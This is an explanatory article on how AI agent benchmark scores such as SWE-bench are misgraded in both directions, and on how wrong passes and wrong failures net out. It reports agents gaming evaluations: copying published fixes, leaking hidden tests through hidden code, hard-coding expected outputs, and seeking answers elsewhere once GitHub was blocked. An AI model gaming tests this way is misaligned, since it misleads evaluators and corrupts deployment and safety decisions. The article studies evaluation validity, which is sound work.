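# Do the errors in AI agent benchmark scores cancel out?

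## How one benchmark score can be too high and too low at once

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by running commands or using tools, for example to read files, edit code, query a database or click through a website. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for testing agents, with a procedure that marks each attempt as a pass or a failure. The score is the percentage of tasks the agent solved. AI companies quote these scores when they announce new models, and OpenAI also uses them in its deployment and safety decisions, according to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

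Benchmarks are usually marked automatically, and the marking can be wrong in both directions. Sometimes an agent passes without having done the work, which pushes the score above its real success rate, and sometimes it does the work but fails, which pushes the score below that rate. A single benchmark can have both errors. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used coding benchmarks, partly because its tests reject correct work.

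### One run, from task text to headline score

That benchmark belongs to a family that supplies much of the evidence on misgrading. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced the original in *SWE-bench*, building it from material on GitHub, the website where programmers share and discuss code. They paired issues, in which users report bugs or ask for features, with the code changes human programmers made to resolve them. From about 90,000 code changes in 12 popular Python projects, they kept only those that resolved an issue and came with new or altered tests, at least one of which failed before the change and passed after it. That left 2,294 tasks. Each task includes the human change as the reference solution, which many papers call the "gold patch".

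OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents one of these tasks as an example of a good one. The task comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user had reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The agent receives this report and a copy of SymPy from before the fix. The copy sits in an environment, a self-contained computer system with the right version of Python and the supporting packages, where the agent can run commands.

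A harness is the software that connects the model to this environment, gives the agent its tools and runs the evaluation. When the model requests a file, the harness opens it and returns the text. The model might then request an edit, and the exchange continues until the agent submits its work or runs out of turns. The harness also saves the trajectory, the full record of what the agent did.

The grader is a set of tests that the agent has not seen. Some failed before the human fix and passed after it. For the SymPy task, the new test checks that `kernS` returns the right algebraic expression for the text in the user's report. Other tests passed both before and after the fix, and they catch edits that repair the reported bug but break something else. Jimenez and colleagues report a median of 51 of these additional tests per task. The harness applies the agent's edit, runs all the tests, and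 records a pass only if every one passes. An agent that passes 300 of 500 tasks gets a headline score of 60%.

Benchmarks outside programming need other graders. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking task where the grader can check the database for the reservation instead of relying on the agent's message that it booked the flight. For a question with a written answer, the grader may compare the agent's text with a stored answer or use a second language model to judge it.

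SWE-bench has two main successors, and both keep its design of real code changes, hidden tests and a reference solution. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released the first, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024. They had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of the original tasks for vague descriptions and for tests that would reject valid solutions. Three developers reviewed each task, and a serious objection from any of them removed it. The final 500 tasks came from those that remained. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI built the second, *SWE-Bench Pro*, which has 1,865 harder tasks, 731 of them public, from 41 code repositories. Its reference solutions average 107 lines of code across four files, compared with 33 lines in fewer than two files for the original. Deng and colleagues also added a list of requirements to each task and, where needed, the names of the functions that the tests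 call, because a valid solution that used other names would fail.

Two scores on the same benchmark are not always comparable even when every grade is right, because they can measure different things. Anthropic stresses that a score reflects the model and the harness together. OpenAI reported in 2024 that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks, ran from 2.7% in an early harness to 28.3% in a better one. For this reason, the maintainers of SWE-bench keep a separate leaderboard on which every model runs in the same minimal harness. The set of tasks can differ too. The *SWE-bench Verified* page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, reports scores on only the 484 of 500 tasks that Epoch AI validated on its own infrastructure.

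### Four possible outcomes of a run

Suppose an expert with unlimited time could inspect every run and decide whether the work meets a stated standard for a solve. Choosing that standard is hard. Anthropic describes a run on a customer-service benchmark in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's booking policy. The run counted as a failure under the task as written, although in Anthropic's view the customer got a better result. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that run was a solve. But once someone has chosen a standard, every run falls into exactly one of four groups.

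| | The work meets the standard | The work does not meet the standard |
|---|---|---|
| The grader marks a pass | Right pass | Wrong pass |
| The grader marks a failure | Wrong failure | Right failure |

A task from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, shows how a benchmark can wrongly fail a reasonable solution. The issue was that a function accepted a setting called `copy` but ignored it. A programmer could sensibly respond by making the setting work. But the hidden test passes only if the code warns that the setting is being deprecated, in the exact words the project's maintainers chose in a discussion the agent couldn't see. OpenAI called the task nearly impossible to solve and used it to explain why the original SWE-bench needed screening.

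Wrong passes happen when tests check too little. In the SymPy task, an agent could leave the bug alone and add a line that returns the right answer for the single text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. It would pass the new test, which tries only that text. OpenAI's annotators gave this test their best rating, and they were right by their own criteria, because they were rating whether the tests would reject valid solutions. They had no rating scale for whether the tests would accept invalid ones, only a free-text box for other problems, so careful screening for wrong failures can leave wrong passes almost untouched.

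Both kinds of mistake can occur even when the test is well written. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the validity of the task from that of the outcome check. A task is valid when an agent can complete it if and only if the agent has the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure. Shortcuts break this condition and produce wrong passes, while impossible tasks produce wrong failures. An outcome check is valid when it gives a positive result if and only if the agent has completed the task. The paper's example of a faulty task setup is τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that includes some requests the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returns nothing passes those tasks without looking up any rules.

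A faulty task does not always produce a misgraded run. If 10 out of 100 tasks have tests that no honest solution can pass, and an agent does correct work on six of them, those six runs are wrongly graded as failures. On the other four, the agent's work was wrong, so the failing grade is correct. It is therefore hard to estimate the error in a particular agent's score from the share of broken tasks without checking that agent's work on them.

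### The net error and the gross error

The relation between the reported score and the true solve rate follows from counting. The reported score is the share of all runs that the grader passed, so it contains the right passes and the wrong passes. The true solve rate is the share of all runs whose work meets the standard, so it contains the right passes and the wrong failures. The right passes appear in both. Taking the wrong passes out of the reported score and putting the wrong failures in gives:

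**true solve rate = reported score − share of wrong passes + share of wrong failures**

Both shares are out of all runs. Moving the terms around gives the net error, which is the reported score minus the true solve rate:

**net error = share of wrong passes − share of wrong failures**

A positive net error means the score is too high, and a negative one means it is too low. The gross error is the fraction of all runs that the grader marked wrongly in either direction.

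In an invented example, an agent attempts 100 tasks once each. The grader passes 60 runs, 50 correctly and 10 wrongly, and fails 40, 30 correctly and 10 wrongly. The reported score is 60%. The true solve rate is also 60%, because the agent solved the 50 tasks that were correctly passed and the 10 that were wrongly failed. The net error is zero, but the gross error is 20% because 20 of the 100 grades are wrong.

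With the same reported score of 60% and gross error of 20%, the true solve rate depends on the mix of mistakes. If all 20 mistakes are wrong passes, the true solve rate is 40%. If all 20 are wrong failures, it is 80%. Knowing only that a grader errs on a fifth of runs therefore leaves a 40-point range for the true solve rate. The gross error limits the size of the net error but does not determine its sign.

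Gross error can do harm even when the net error is zero. A fifth of the grades are still wrong, which matters to anyone who trains a model on them or uses the list of passed tasks to learn what the agent can do. It also distorts comparisons between agents. Suppose a second agent also solves 60 of the 100 tasks and has 10 correct solutions rejected, but never takes a shortcut or gets a bad solution past the tests. Its reported score is 50%, ten points below the first agent's, although the two are equally capable. The first agent's score is accurate even though more of its runs were misgraded.

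An agent's behaviour varies from run to run, so a score also carries ordinary sampling error, about two percentage points either way for a 60% score on 500 independent tasks. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the variation between runs, but it doesn't correct a test that rejects the same correct solution every time. The two kinds of mistake also have separate causes, since one comes from a test that is too strict and the other from a shortcut left open in the environment. There is therefore no general reason for them to be equal in number, and they cancel in the example only by luck.

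### What "24% wrong failures" can mean

Percentages of wrong failures are easy to misread because authors use different denominators. For example, an audit of the same 100 runs, with a reported score of 60% and 10 wrong passes, might find "24% wrong failures".

If the 24% is a share of all 100 runs, there are 24 wrong failures. If it is a share of the 40 failed runs, there are 9.6. If it is a share of all correct solutions, the 50 right passes make up the other 76%, so there are 50 ÷ 0.76, or 65.8, correct solutions, and 15.8 of them are wrong failures.

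| "24%" as a share of | Wrong failures per 100 runs | True solve rate | Net error |
|---|---|---|---|
| all runs | 24.0 | 74.0% | −14.0 points |
| failed runs | 9.6 | 59.6% | +0.4 points |
| correct solutions | 15.8 | 65.8% | −5.8 points |

Depending on how it is read, the same phrase describes a score that is 14 points too low, moderately too low or nearly right. The gap between the readings also depends on the agent's score. For an agent that scores 90%, a quarter of the failed runs would be only two or three runs in a hundred, and 24% of all runs would be impossible because only 10% failed.

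VentureBeat's report on an audit of one coding benchmark has this ambiguity. VentureBeat wrote that the graders "rejected correct implementations 24% of the time". Literally, this means they rejected 24% of correct solutions, but readers can't tell from the sentence whether the auditors divided by the number of correct solutions or by the number of all runs.

The percentage of wrong passes also depends on the base. In the example, the 10 wrong passes are 10% of all runs, 17% of the passes and 25% of the runs whose work fell short. The identity uses shares of all runs, so a percentage of wrong passes or wrong failures given here without a stated base is a share of all runs. Figures on other bases need converting first. Multiplying a share of the failed runs by the fraction of runs that failed gives a share of all runs. Converting a share of the correct solutions requires an estimate of the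 right passes, which depends on an estimate of the wrong passes.

### The question in three parts

Auditing only one kind of error can't show whether the errors cancel. In the invented example, someone who audited only the failures would find 10 wrong ones and put the true solve rate at 70%. Someone who audited only the passes would also find 10 wrong ones and put it at 50%. Both would have counted correctly, but the first estimate would be ten points too high and the second ten points too low. So we first need to know whether anyone has measured the net error of a real benchmark, with both kinds of error measured on the same agent's runs and against the same standard.

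The net error could well make scores too high on one benchmark and too low on another. A benchmark that gives function names in advance removes one source of wrong failures, and one whose published fixes the agent can reach makes wrong passes more likely.

The net error may also change as agents improve. A grader can wrongly fail only runs with correct work and wrongly pass only runs without it, so a more capable agent creates more chances for wrong failures and fewer for wrong passes. But a more capable agent may also be better at finding shortcuts that pass without correct work. If the net error does change, some of the rise in a benchmark's scores over the years comes from that change rather than from progress.

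## Deciding what counts as a correct solve

Whether a run counts as a wrong pass or a wrong failure depends on the standard for a correct solve. Changing the standard can change the net error, even from negative to positive, while every grade stays the same. So anyone who wants to know whether a score is too high has to choose the standard before counting mistakes.

For a coding task there are at least four candidates:

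- The hidden-test standard: the agent's change passes the hidden tests.
- The instruction standard: the change does what the task text asks.
- The no-lookup standard: the change does what the task text asks, and the agent did not look up the answer.
- The maintainer standard: the programmers who run the project would accept the change into their code.

### The four standards on one task

One task in SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. The issue asks for a way to let people edit existing records through a set of forms but not create new ones. Django's maintainers added a parameter called `edit_only`, and the hidden tests use that name. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* points out that the issue never mentions that name.

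Suppose four agents attempt this task. The first adds a working parameter but calls it `can_create`, which would fit Django's existing `can_delete`. The second remembers the name `edit_only` from its training data. The third finds the maintainers' change on GitHub and copies it. The fourth guesses the name correctly, but its code is so repetitive that the maintainers would send it back. Only the first agent fails the tests, so the reported score is 75%.

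| Run | Hidden tests | Instructions | No lookup | Maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `can_create`, works | no | yes | yes | no |
| `edit_only`, remembered | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `edit_only`, copied from GitHub | yes | yes | no | yes |
| `edit_only`, guessed, messy code | yes | yes | yes | no |
| True solve rate | 75% | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Net error | 0 | −25 points | 0 | +25 points |

The same four grades make the score 25 points too low, exactly right or 25 points too high, depending on what counts as a correct solve. Some entries are debatable. A lenient maintainer might accept `can_create`, and a strict evaluator might count remembering the published name as a kind of lookup. Either change would move a column by 25 points.

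The net error under the hidden-test standard is always zero, because the grader and the standard are the same. The standard is easy to apply and repeatable, but it can't show whether the tests are any good. OpenAI's 2024 description of the benchmark uses this standard, but also says that some of the tests are unrelated to the issue.

The instruction standard is fairer to the agent, which sees the task text and not the tests. However, somebody has to interpret the text when it is vague. The no-lookup standard suits claims about how an agent would handle a bug that nobody has fixed yet, but it requires reading the trajectory, because a copied fix and an original one can look identical. The maintainer standard is the closest to practical usefulness, though it includes conventions that the agent may never have seen.

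### What maintainers said about patches that passed

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured how much the hidden-test standard and the maintainer standard differ. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one from pytest (a testing tool). Together these projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that agents had written in Epoch AI's runs of the benchmark. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

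For each patch, the maintainers decided whether they would accept it or request changes, and gave a main reason for any rejection. They did not know whether a human or a model had written a patch, although METR concedes that they could sometimes have guessed. As a control, METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already merged into their code. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these.

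Across the five models, the share of runs that passed the tests was on average 34.9 percentage points higher than the share that the maintainers accepted. METR's main figure is smaller, 24.2 points with a standard error of 2.7, because METR divides each acceptance rate by 68%, the rate at which maintainers accepted human patches. An acceptance rate of 34%, for example, becomes 50%. The two gaps imply that about 58% of runs passed the tests and maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

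Dividing by 68% is right if reviewers reject good agent patches as often as they rejected the human ones, and never accept a bad patch. The 68% also comes from a control group of only 47 patches. Sampling error alone would allow a true acceptance rate from about 55% to 81%, and so an adjusted gap of roughly 16 to 30 points. METR's intervals leave this uncertainty out. The gap is positive across the whole range, so its direction looks more certain than its size.

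The study's design could have widened or narrowed the gap. Maintainers who recognised an old human patch may have gone easier on it, which would make the agents look worse. But METR also told the reviewers that the patches had passed automated tests, and asked them not to mind if a patch added no new tests, both of which probably helped the agents. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it's hard to say how much of that spread comes from the projects and how much from the reviewers.

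Some of the rejected patches did not fix the issue or broke other code, so they are wrong passes under both the instruction standard and the maintainer standard. Others worked but had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, and these are wrong passes only under the maintainer standard. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, METR saw little change in the share of accepted patches, but many tasks moved from failing the tests to failing on code quality alone. Someone using the instruction standard would count that as progress. METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after review.

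Actual merge decisions are a noisier standard than METR's reviews. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) written by agents on GitHub. Projects merged 83% of those from OpenAI Codex and 43% of those from GitHub Copilot, but the agents were working on different tasks, so the difference is weak evidence of their relative ability. Some pull requests go unmerged for reasons unrelated to the code. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) lists workflow and timing among the reasons, along with failing tests and incomplete work. Projects can also merge changes that don't deserve it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow code and found that for most of the merged fixes, the accompanying tests also pass on the unfixed code.

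Standards for paid work can be stricter still. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

### METR's assumption that the tests never fail good work

METR's main analysis treats every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would have rejected, which assumes that the benchmark has no wrong failures. Under that assumption, the gap between the two rates consists entirely of wrong passes. If the maintainers would have accepted some of the failed patches, the real gap is smaller.

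METR defends the assumption by pointing out that human developers had already screened SWE-bench Verified for tests that reject valid fixes. It also had maintainers review 31 patches that failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and they found a wrongly rejected patch on only one issue (3.7%). METR reports that correcting for this rate gives similar results. But the 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, not a random sample, so the 3.7% may not be typical.

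For the adjusted gap to disappear, maintainers would have to accept about 39% of the patches that failed the tests. About 42% of runs failed. If maintainers would have accepted a fraction *f* of those, the unadjusted gap would shrink by 42 × *f* points, and the adjusted gap by 42 × *f* ÷ 0.68, or about 62 × *f*. At METR's 3.7%, the adjusted gap falls from 24 points to 22. But METR's figure comes from one issue in 27, which is statistically compatible with a rate as high as 19%, and that rate would leave a gap of about 12 points.

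Another audit of the benchmark suggests that 3.7% is too low. OpenAI examined the tasks in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct work. If the same share of METR's failed runs were on tasks like these, and the work on them was as good as the work that passed, maintainers would have accepted about 23% of the failed patches, since they accepted about 39% of the passing ones. The adjusted gap would then be about 10 points. This rough calculation is probably generous to the agents, because models tend to do worse work on the tasks they often fail. By this estimate, wrong failures could cancel more than half of the gap but not reverse it.

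The result applies only to the maintainer standard. METR didn't ask its reviewers to judge patches solely on whether they did what the issue text said. Under that standard, patches rejected for style would no longer count as wrong passes, and the balance of errors could be quite different.

### Three time horizons for one model

The choice of standard matters even more when the result is a time horizon instead of a percentage. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes half the time. METR estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's at about 50 minutes using the test results and about 8 minutes using the maintainers' judgments. METR cautions that SWE-bench tasks cover too narrow a range of lengths for precise estimates.

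METR (2026) faced a similar choice in June when it used its suite of software tasks to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the evaluation environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

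METR normally counts cheating as failure. Under that rule, the model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR dropped the cheating runs, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was more than 270 hours. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

Each treatment makes an assumption about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes that it would have solved none of those tasks honestly, which is probably too harsh. Counting them as successes follows the hidden-test standard, under which any run that passes the tests is a solve. Dropping them assumes that the remaining runs are representative, and they were not, because without the cheating runs METR had no data for several of the long tasks that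 are most informative about a strong model.

The estimates are so far apart because of how METR calculates the horizon. It fits a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. If the model fails few of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% at a length beyond them, where there are no tasks to check it against. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, so the 71-hour and 270-hour estimates are both extrapolations.

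The treatment of cheating moved the time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of at least 24. Other problems with time horizons look modest by comparison. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated that horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human completion times were systematically wrong by as much as people usually differ.

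METR relied instead on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It has since revised the suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Longer tasks reduce the need to extrapolate but don't settle how to count a run that cheats.

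### When looking something up is part of the job

Programmers constantly look things up, and a good agent should too. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an article from the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain accepts that some evaluations should allow broad access because using the available context is part of what they test. He objects to access that changes what the score means. When he re-ran SWE-Bench Pro without access to the published fixes, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

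A reasonable test is whether the material would have existed when the issue was still open. A library's manual or a discussion of a similar bug in another project would pass, but the project's own fix for this bug would not. An agent can find that fix only because the benchmark uses old bugs, so finding it is weak evidence of how the agent would do on a new one.

There is a decent argument for counting a copied fix as a correct solve. Plenty of real users run old versions of software, and the fix they need has often already been published. An engineer who ignored it and wrote a new one would be wasting the user's time. Copying the published fix is therefore a right pass if the claim is that an agent can resolve problems for such users, but a wrong pass if the claim is that it can repair bugs nobody has repaired.

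What the agent was told also matters, because under the second half of METR's definition a strategy is cheating if the task disallows it. An agent that searches the web without being told not to has broken no rule, even if its run is a wrong pass under the no-lookup standard. Instructions can also change how agents behave. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika, who worked on a benchmark of cheating at the Center for AI Safety, says that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes help. METR likewise thinks that prompts and the wording of tasks affect how often models cheat. Two evaluators with the same standard could therefore get different scores from the same model because only one of them stated the rule.

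### When an agent guesses what the task left out

A real model has also remembered `edit_only`. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on the Django task, the model correctly noted that the parameter was added around version 4.1.

This should count as a solve under the instruction standard, because the user asked for a way to prevent new records and got one, and the name does no harm. The grader is wrong in the other runs, where it fails equally good work that uses a different name. Taking the pass away from GPT-5.2 would not correct those failures. This agent's grade is therefore right under the instruction standard, but the benchmark still favours it over an agent that remembers Django less well.

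The case against counting it is that the agent passed by remembering the name. On a new project, the training data would contain no release notes, and the agent would have to guess. An evaluator who cares about new projects can treat recall as lookup, but will have trouble enforcing the rule. OpenAI could spot the recall because it could read the model's reasoning, but in most runs a remembered name and a lucky guess would produce the same patch. Where evaluators can't tell the two apart, correcting the test for all agents is probably better than judging how each one got the name.

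### What to do with tasks that nobody can solve honestly

An unsolvable task is one that no honest solution can pass. An evaluator can leave it in and count it as a failure, drop it from the benchmark, or repair it and run the agent again.

A hypothetical benchmark has 100 tasks, ten of which are impossible to pass because their tests demand something the instructions never mention. An agent passes 60 of the other 90. It does what the instructions ask on four of the ten, but fails the tests on all ten. If a correct solve means doing what the instructions ask, the agent's true solve rate is 64%.

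| Treatment of the ten tasks | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 60 ÷ 100 | 60.0% |
| Drop | 60 ÷ 90 | 66.7% |
| Repair and run again, if the agent solves the same four | 64 ÷ 100 | 64.0% |

Counting the ten tasks as failures makes the score four points too low. Dropping them makes it almost three points too high, because the agent solved 40% of them and 66.7% of the rest. Dropping them gives the right score only when the two rates are equal. If the unsolvable tasks are harder than average, which seems likely when evaluators find them by looking at what models fail, dropping them will make the score too high.

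Some people will still prefer to count unsolvable tasks as failures. This keeps new scores comparable with old ones and prevents the evaluator from removing inconvenient tasks after seeing the results. But it also caps the score, at 90% in this example, and a reader who doesn't know about the cap will mistake it for a limit of the agent. Any agent that scores above the cap must have taken a shortcut somewhere, so unsolvable tasks can be useful for catching shortcuts even after they are excluded from the score.

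Dropping flawed tasks takes less work than repairing them, and it is common. Epoch AI's 484-task version of SWE-bench Verified is one example, and METR removed flawed tasks when it updated its suite in January 2026, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*. Removing a flawed task for every model is much safer than removing the runs in which one model cheated, because removing those runs lets the model's own behaviour decide which tasks count towards its score. That is how METR lost its data on long tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol.

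Repair is the best choice when someone has the resources for it, because the agent is still measured on the task. But the repaired benchmark is a new one, so old scores don't carry over and agents have to be rerun. Some tasks can't be repaired. If two requirements contradict each other and nobody knows which one the author meant, no work could meet the instruction standard, so there is no true result to recover and the task should be removed.

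### How to state the choice

Jain advises evaluators to decide what behaviour to measure, build the harness around it, and describe the setup alongside the results. If someone wants to correct a score for misgrading, the description needs to cover the standard for a solve, who judged it, what the agent could look up and whether anyone told it the limits. It should also cover how the evaluator scored runs that broke the rules, how many tasks were dropped or repaired, and whether that happened before or after the evaluator saw the results.

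An evaluator might write, "A solve is a change that two reviewers judge to do what the issue text asks, made without using the project's later code. We told the agent this rule and counted violations as failures. Before running any models, we dropped 10 of the 100 tasks for all of them." If another reasonable choice would move the score by more than its sampling error, the evaluator should publish the score under each choice, as METR did with its three time horizons.

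## Estimating how much wrong passes add to a score

An agent can get a wrong pass by taking a shortcut, such as finding the published fix and copying it, or by submitting faulty work that the tests don't catch. Evaluators can estimate how much these passes add to a score by reading the trajectories of runs that passed, rerunning the agent without access to the answers, or grading the same work with stronger tests. Each method misses some wrong passes.

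| Method | What it estimates | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading trajectories | The share of passes with a visible shortcut | Answers remembered from training, and whether the agent could have solved the task anyway |
| Sealed re-run | How far the score falls without access to the answers | Remembered answers, and faulty work that weak tests accept |
| Stronger tests | The share of passes with faulty work | Correct work that the agent copied |

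### Reading the trajectories

In its 2026 study, Cursor both read trajectories and did a sealed re-run on SWE-Bench Pro, so we can compare the two methods. Cursor has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a coding tool, trains its own model, Composer 2.5, and prefers its own private benchmark to public ones. But it published unflattering figures for Composer 2.5, which makes the study easier to trust.

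The auditor, itself an AI agent, read 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 at "max", the model's highest effort setting. It judged whether Opus had retrieved the known fix in each run instead of working it out. It saw the task text and the trajectory but not the grade, so the result could not sway its judgment. Jain reports that Opus had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs.

The agent found the fix in two main ways. In 57% of all 731 runs, it found the merged change or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the later fix in the project history that came with the task. These two figures include failed runs, whereas the 63% covers only successes, so at least ten or so runs probably found the published fix and failed anyway.

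NIST, the US standards institute, calls this kind of access solution contamination, because an agent fixing a new bug would have no existing fix to look at. Some cases in Cursor's study were more blatant. One agent found a copy of the benchmark online that included the hidden tests and the reference solution. Another obtained the hidden tests and wrote the expected error message into its code.

Jain doesn't report checking the auditor against human reviewers. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) did check a similar system at Scale AI, in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*. They used it to review 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. One model labels each pass as legitimate, unearned, or unearned through deliberate exploitation. A second model then tries to overturn the label, and if the two disagree, a third decides. The system treats a pass as legitimate unless it finds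 evidence against it.

To test the system, two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs. They agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34 runs, and on the full three-way label in 31. The same researcher was harsher in every disagreement, so they probably disagreed about how strict to be, not about what had happened. The system gave the same label as the researchers on all 31 runs where they fully agreed, but those were presumably the easy ones.

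Some cases are hard to classify even with the whole trajectory. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe an agent at the AI company Poolside that had to reconstruct a graphics program. While searching for similar problems, it found a program that had inspired the task, though the task was not a direct copy of it. They argue that relating a problem to a solved one is a normal engineering skill, so they would not dismiss this as cheating.

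Adams and colleagues also point out that a model acting as judge catches only the shortcuts its designers already know about. They first noticed a problem when a model in training gained 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend, reaching about 64%, without a similar gain on other benchmarks. The cause was that the project history contained the fixes. After they removed the history, agents looked for the answers on GitHub. After they blocked GitHub, agents searched web archives and package registries, which programmers use to download software libraries.

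A remembered answer is even harder to spot, because it leaves no trace in the trajectory unless it appears in the model's reasoning, as it did when GPT-5.2 recalled `edit_only` in the Django task.

### What happened when Cursor closed off the answers

For its sealed re-run, Cursor replaced each project's history with a single snapshot of the code before the fix. It also blocked internet access, except to an approved list of package registries that agents might need to install software. It then reran the agents on SWE-Bench Pro and on SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark of the same type.

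| Model | Benchmark | Standard | Sealed | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |
| Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 points |

The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on either benchmark. Jain also lists the score drops for several models at different effort settings. He doesn't say which benchmark the list covers, but the figures match those for SWE-bench Multilingual.

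| Fall in points | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.9 | – | 0.3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 8.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 3.5 | 3.8 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 1.1 | 2.6 | 3.4 | – |

The drop grows with each generation of Opus. The effect of effort is less consistent. Opus 4.8 lost the most at its two highest settings, but it lost more at low effort than at medium or high, so differences of a point or two are probably noise. Jain says that GPT models generally had smaller gaps. Their gaps are clearly smaller than those of Opus 4.8 at its highest settings, but GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 are close to each other.

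The size of the fall also depends on the setup and the prompt. Cursor used copies of the tasks made before SWE-bench's maintainers removed later fixes from the project histories, so an evaluator with newer copies might see a smaller fall. Agents also tried more shortcuts when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

### Tainted passes and inflated points

Reading the trajectories and re-running the agent seem to give very different estimates. If Opus 4.8 passed 87.1% of the tasks and retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs, then retrieved passes made up about 55 points of its score. But the score fell by only 14 points when Cursor blocked access to the answers, so about three quarters of the retrieved passes were not lost.

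The agent could probably solve most of those tasks itself and looked up the answers because they were available. A tainted pass is one in which the agent took a shortcut, and it is an inflated point only if the agent would have failed without the shortcut. Counting tainted passes therefore doesn't measure how many points the shortcuts added.

The three-quarters figure assumes that the whole fall came from tasks where the agent had retrieved the fix. That may not hold, because the sealed run was a fresh attempt at every task, and the agent could have solved some that it had failed before. But we can calculate a minimum. In the standard run, the agent passed 32.2% of the tasks without retrieving the fix and failed 12.9%. Even if it solved all of these in the sealed run, they would contribute only 45.1 points of its 73.0. The other 27.9 points must come from tasks it had passed after retrieving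 the fix, so it passed at least half of those tasks again.

Counting every tainted pass as a failure would therefore badly underestimate what this agent can do. It would give a score of about 32%, but the same model scored 73% when it had much less access to the answers. METR made the same assumption in the lowest of its three time horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, where it counted every run with cheating as a failure.

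Several other comparisons give similar results. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a frontier model that copied the reference solution on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them (68%). ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) reports that the data company Datacurve found Opus 4.6 taking the fix from the project history in more than 12% of the SWE-Bench Pro runs it reviewed, although Cursor measured a fall of less than one point in that model's score.

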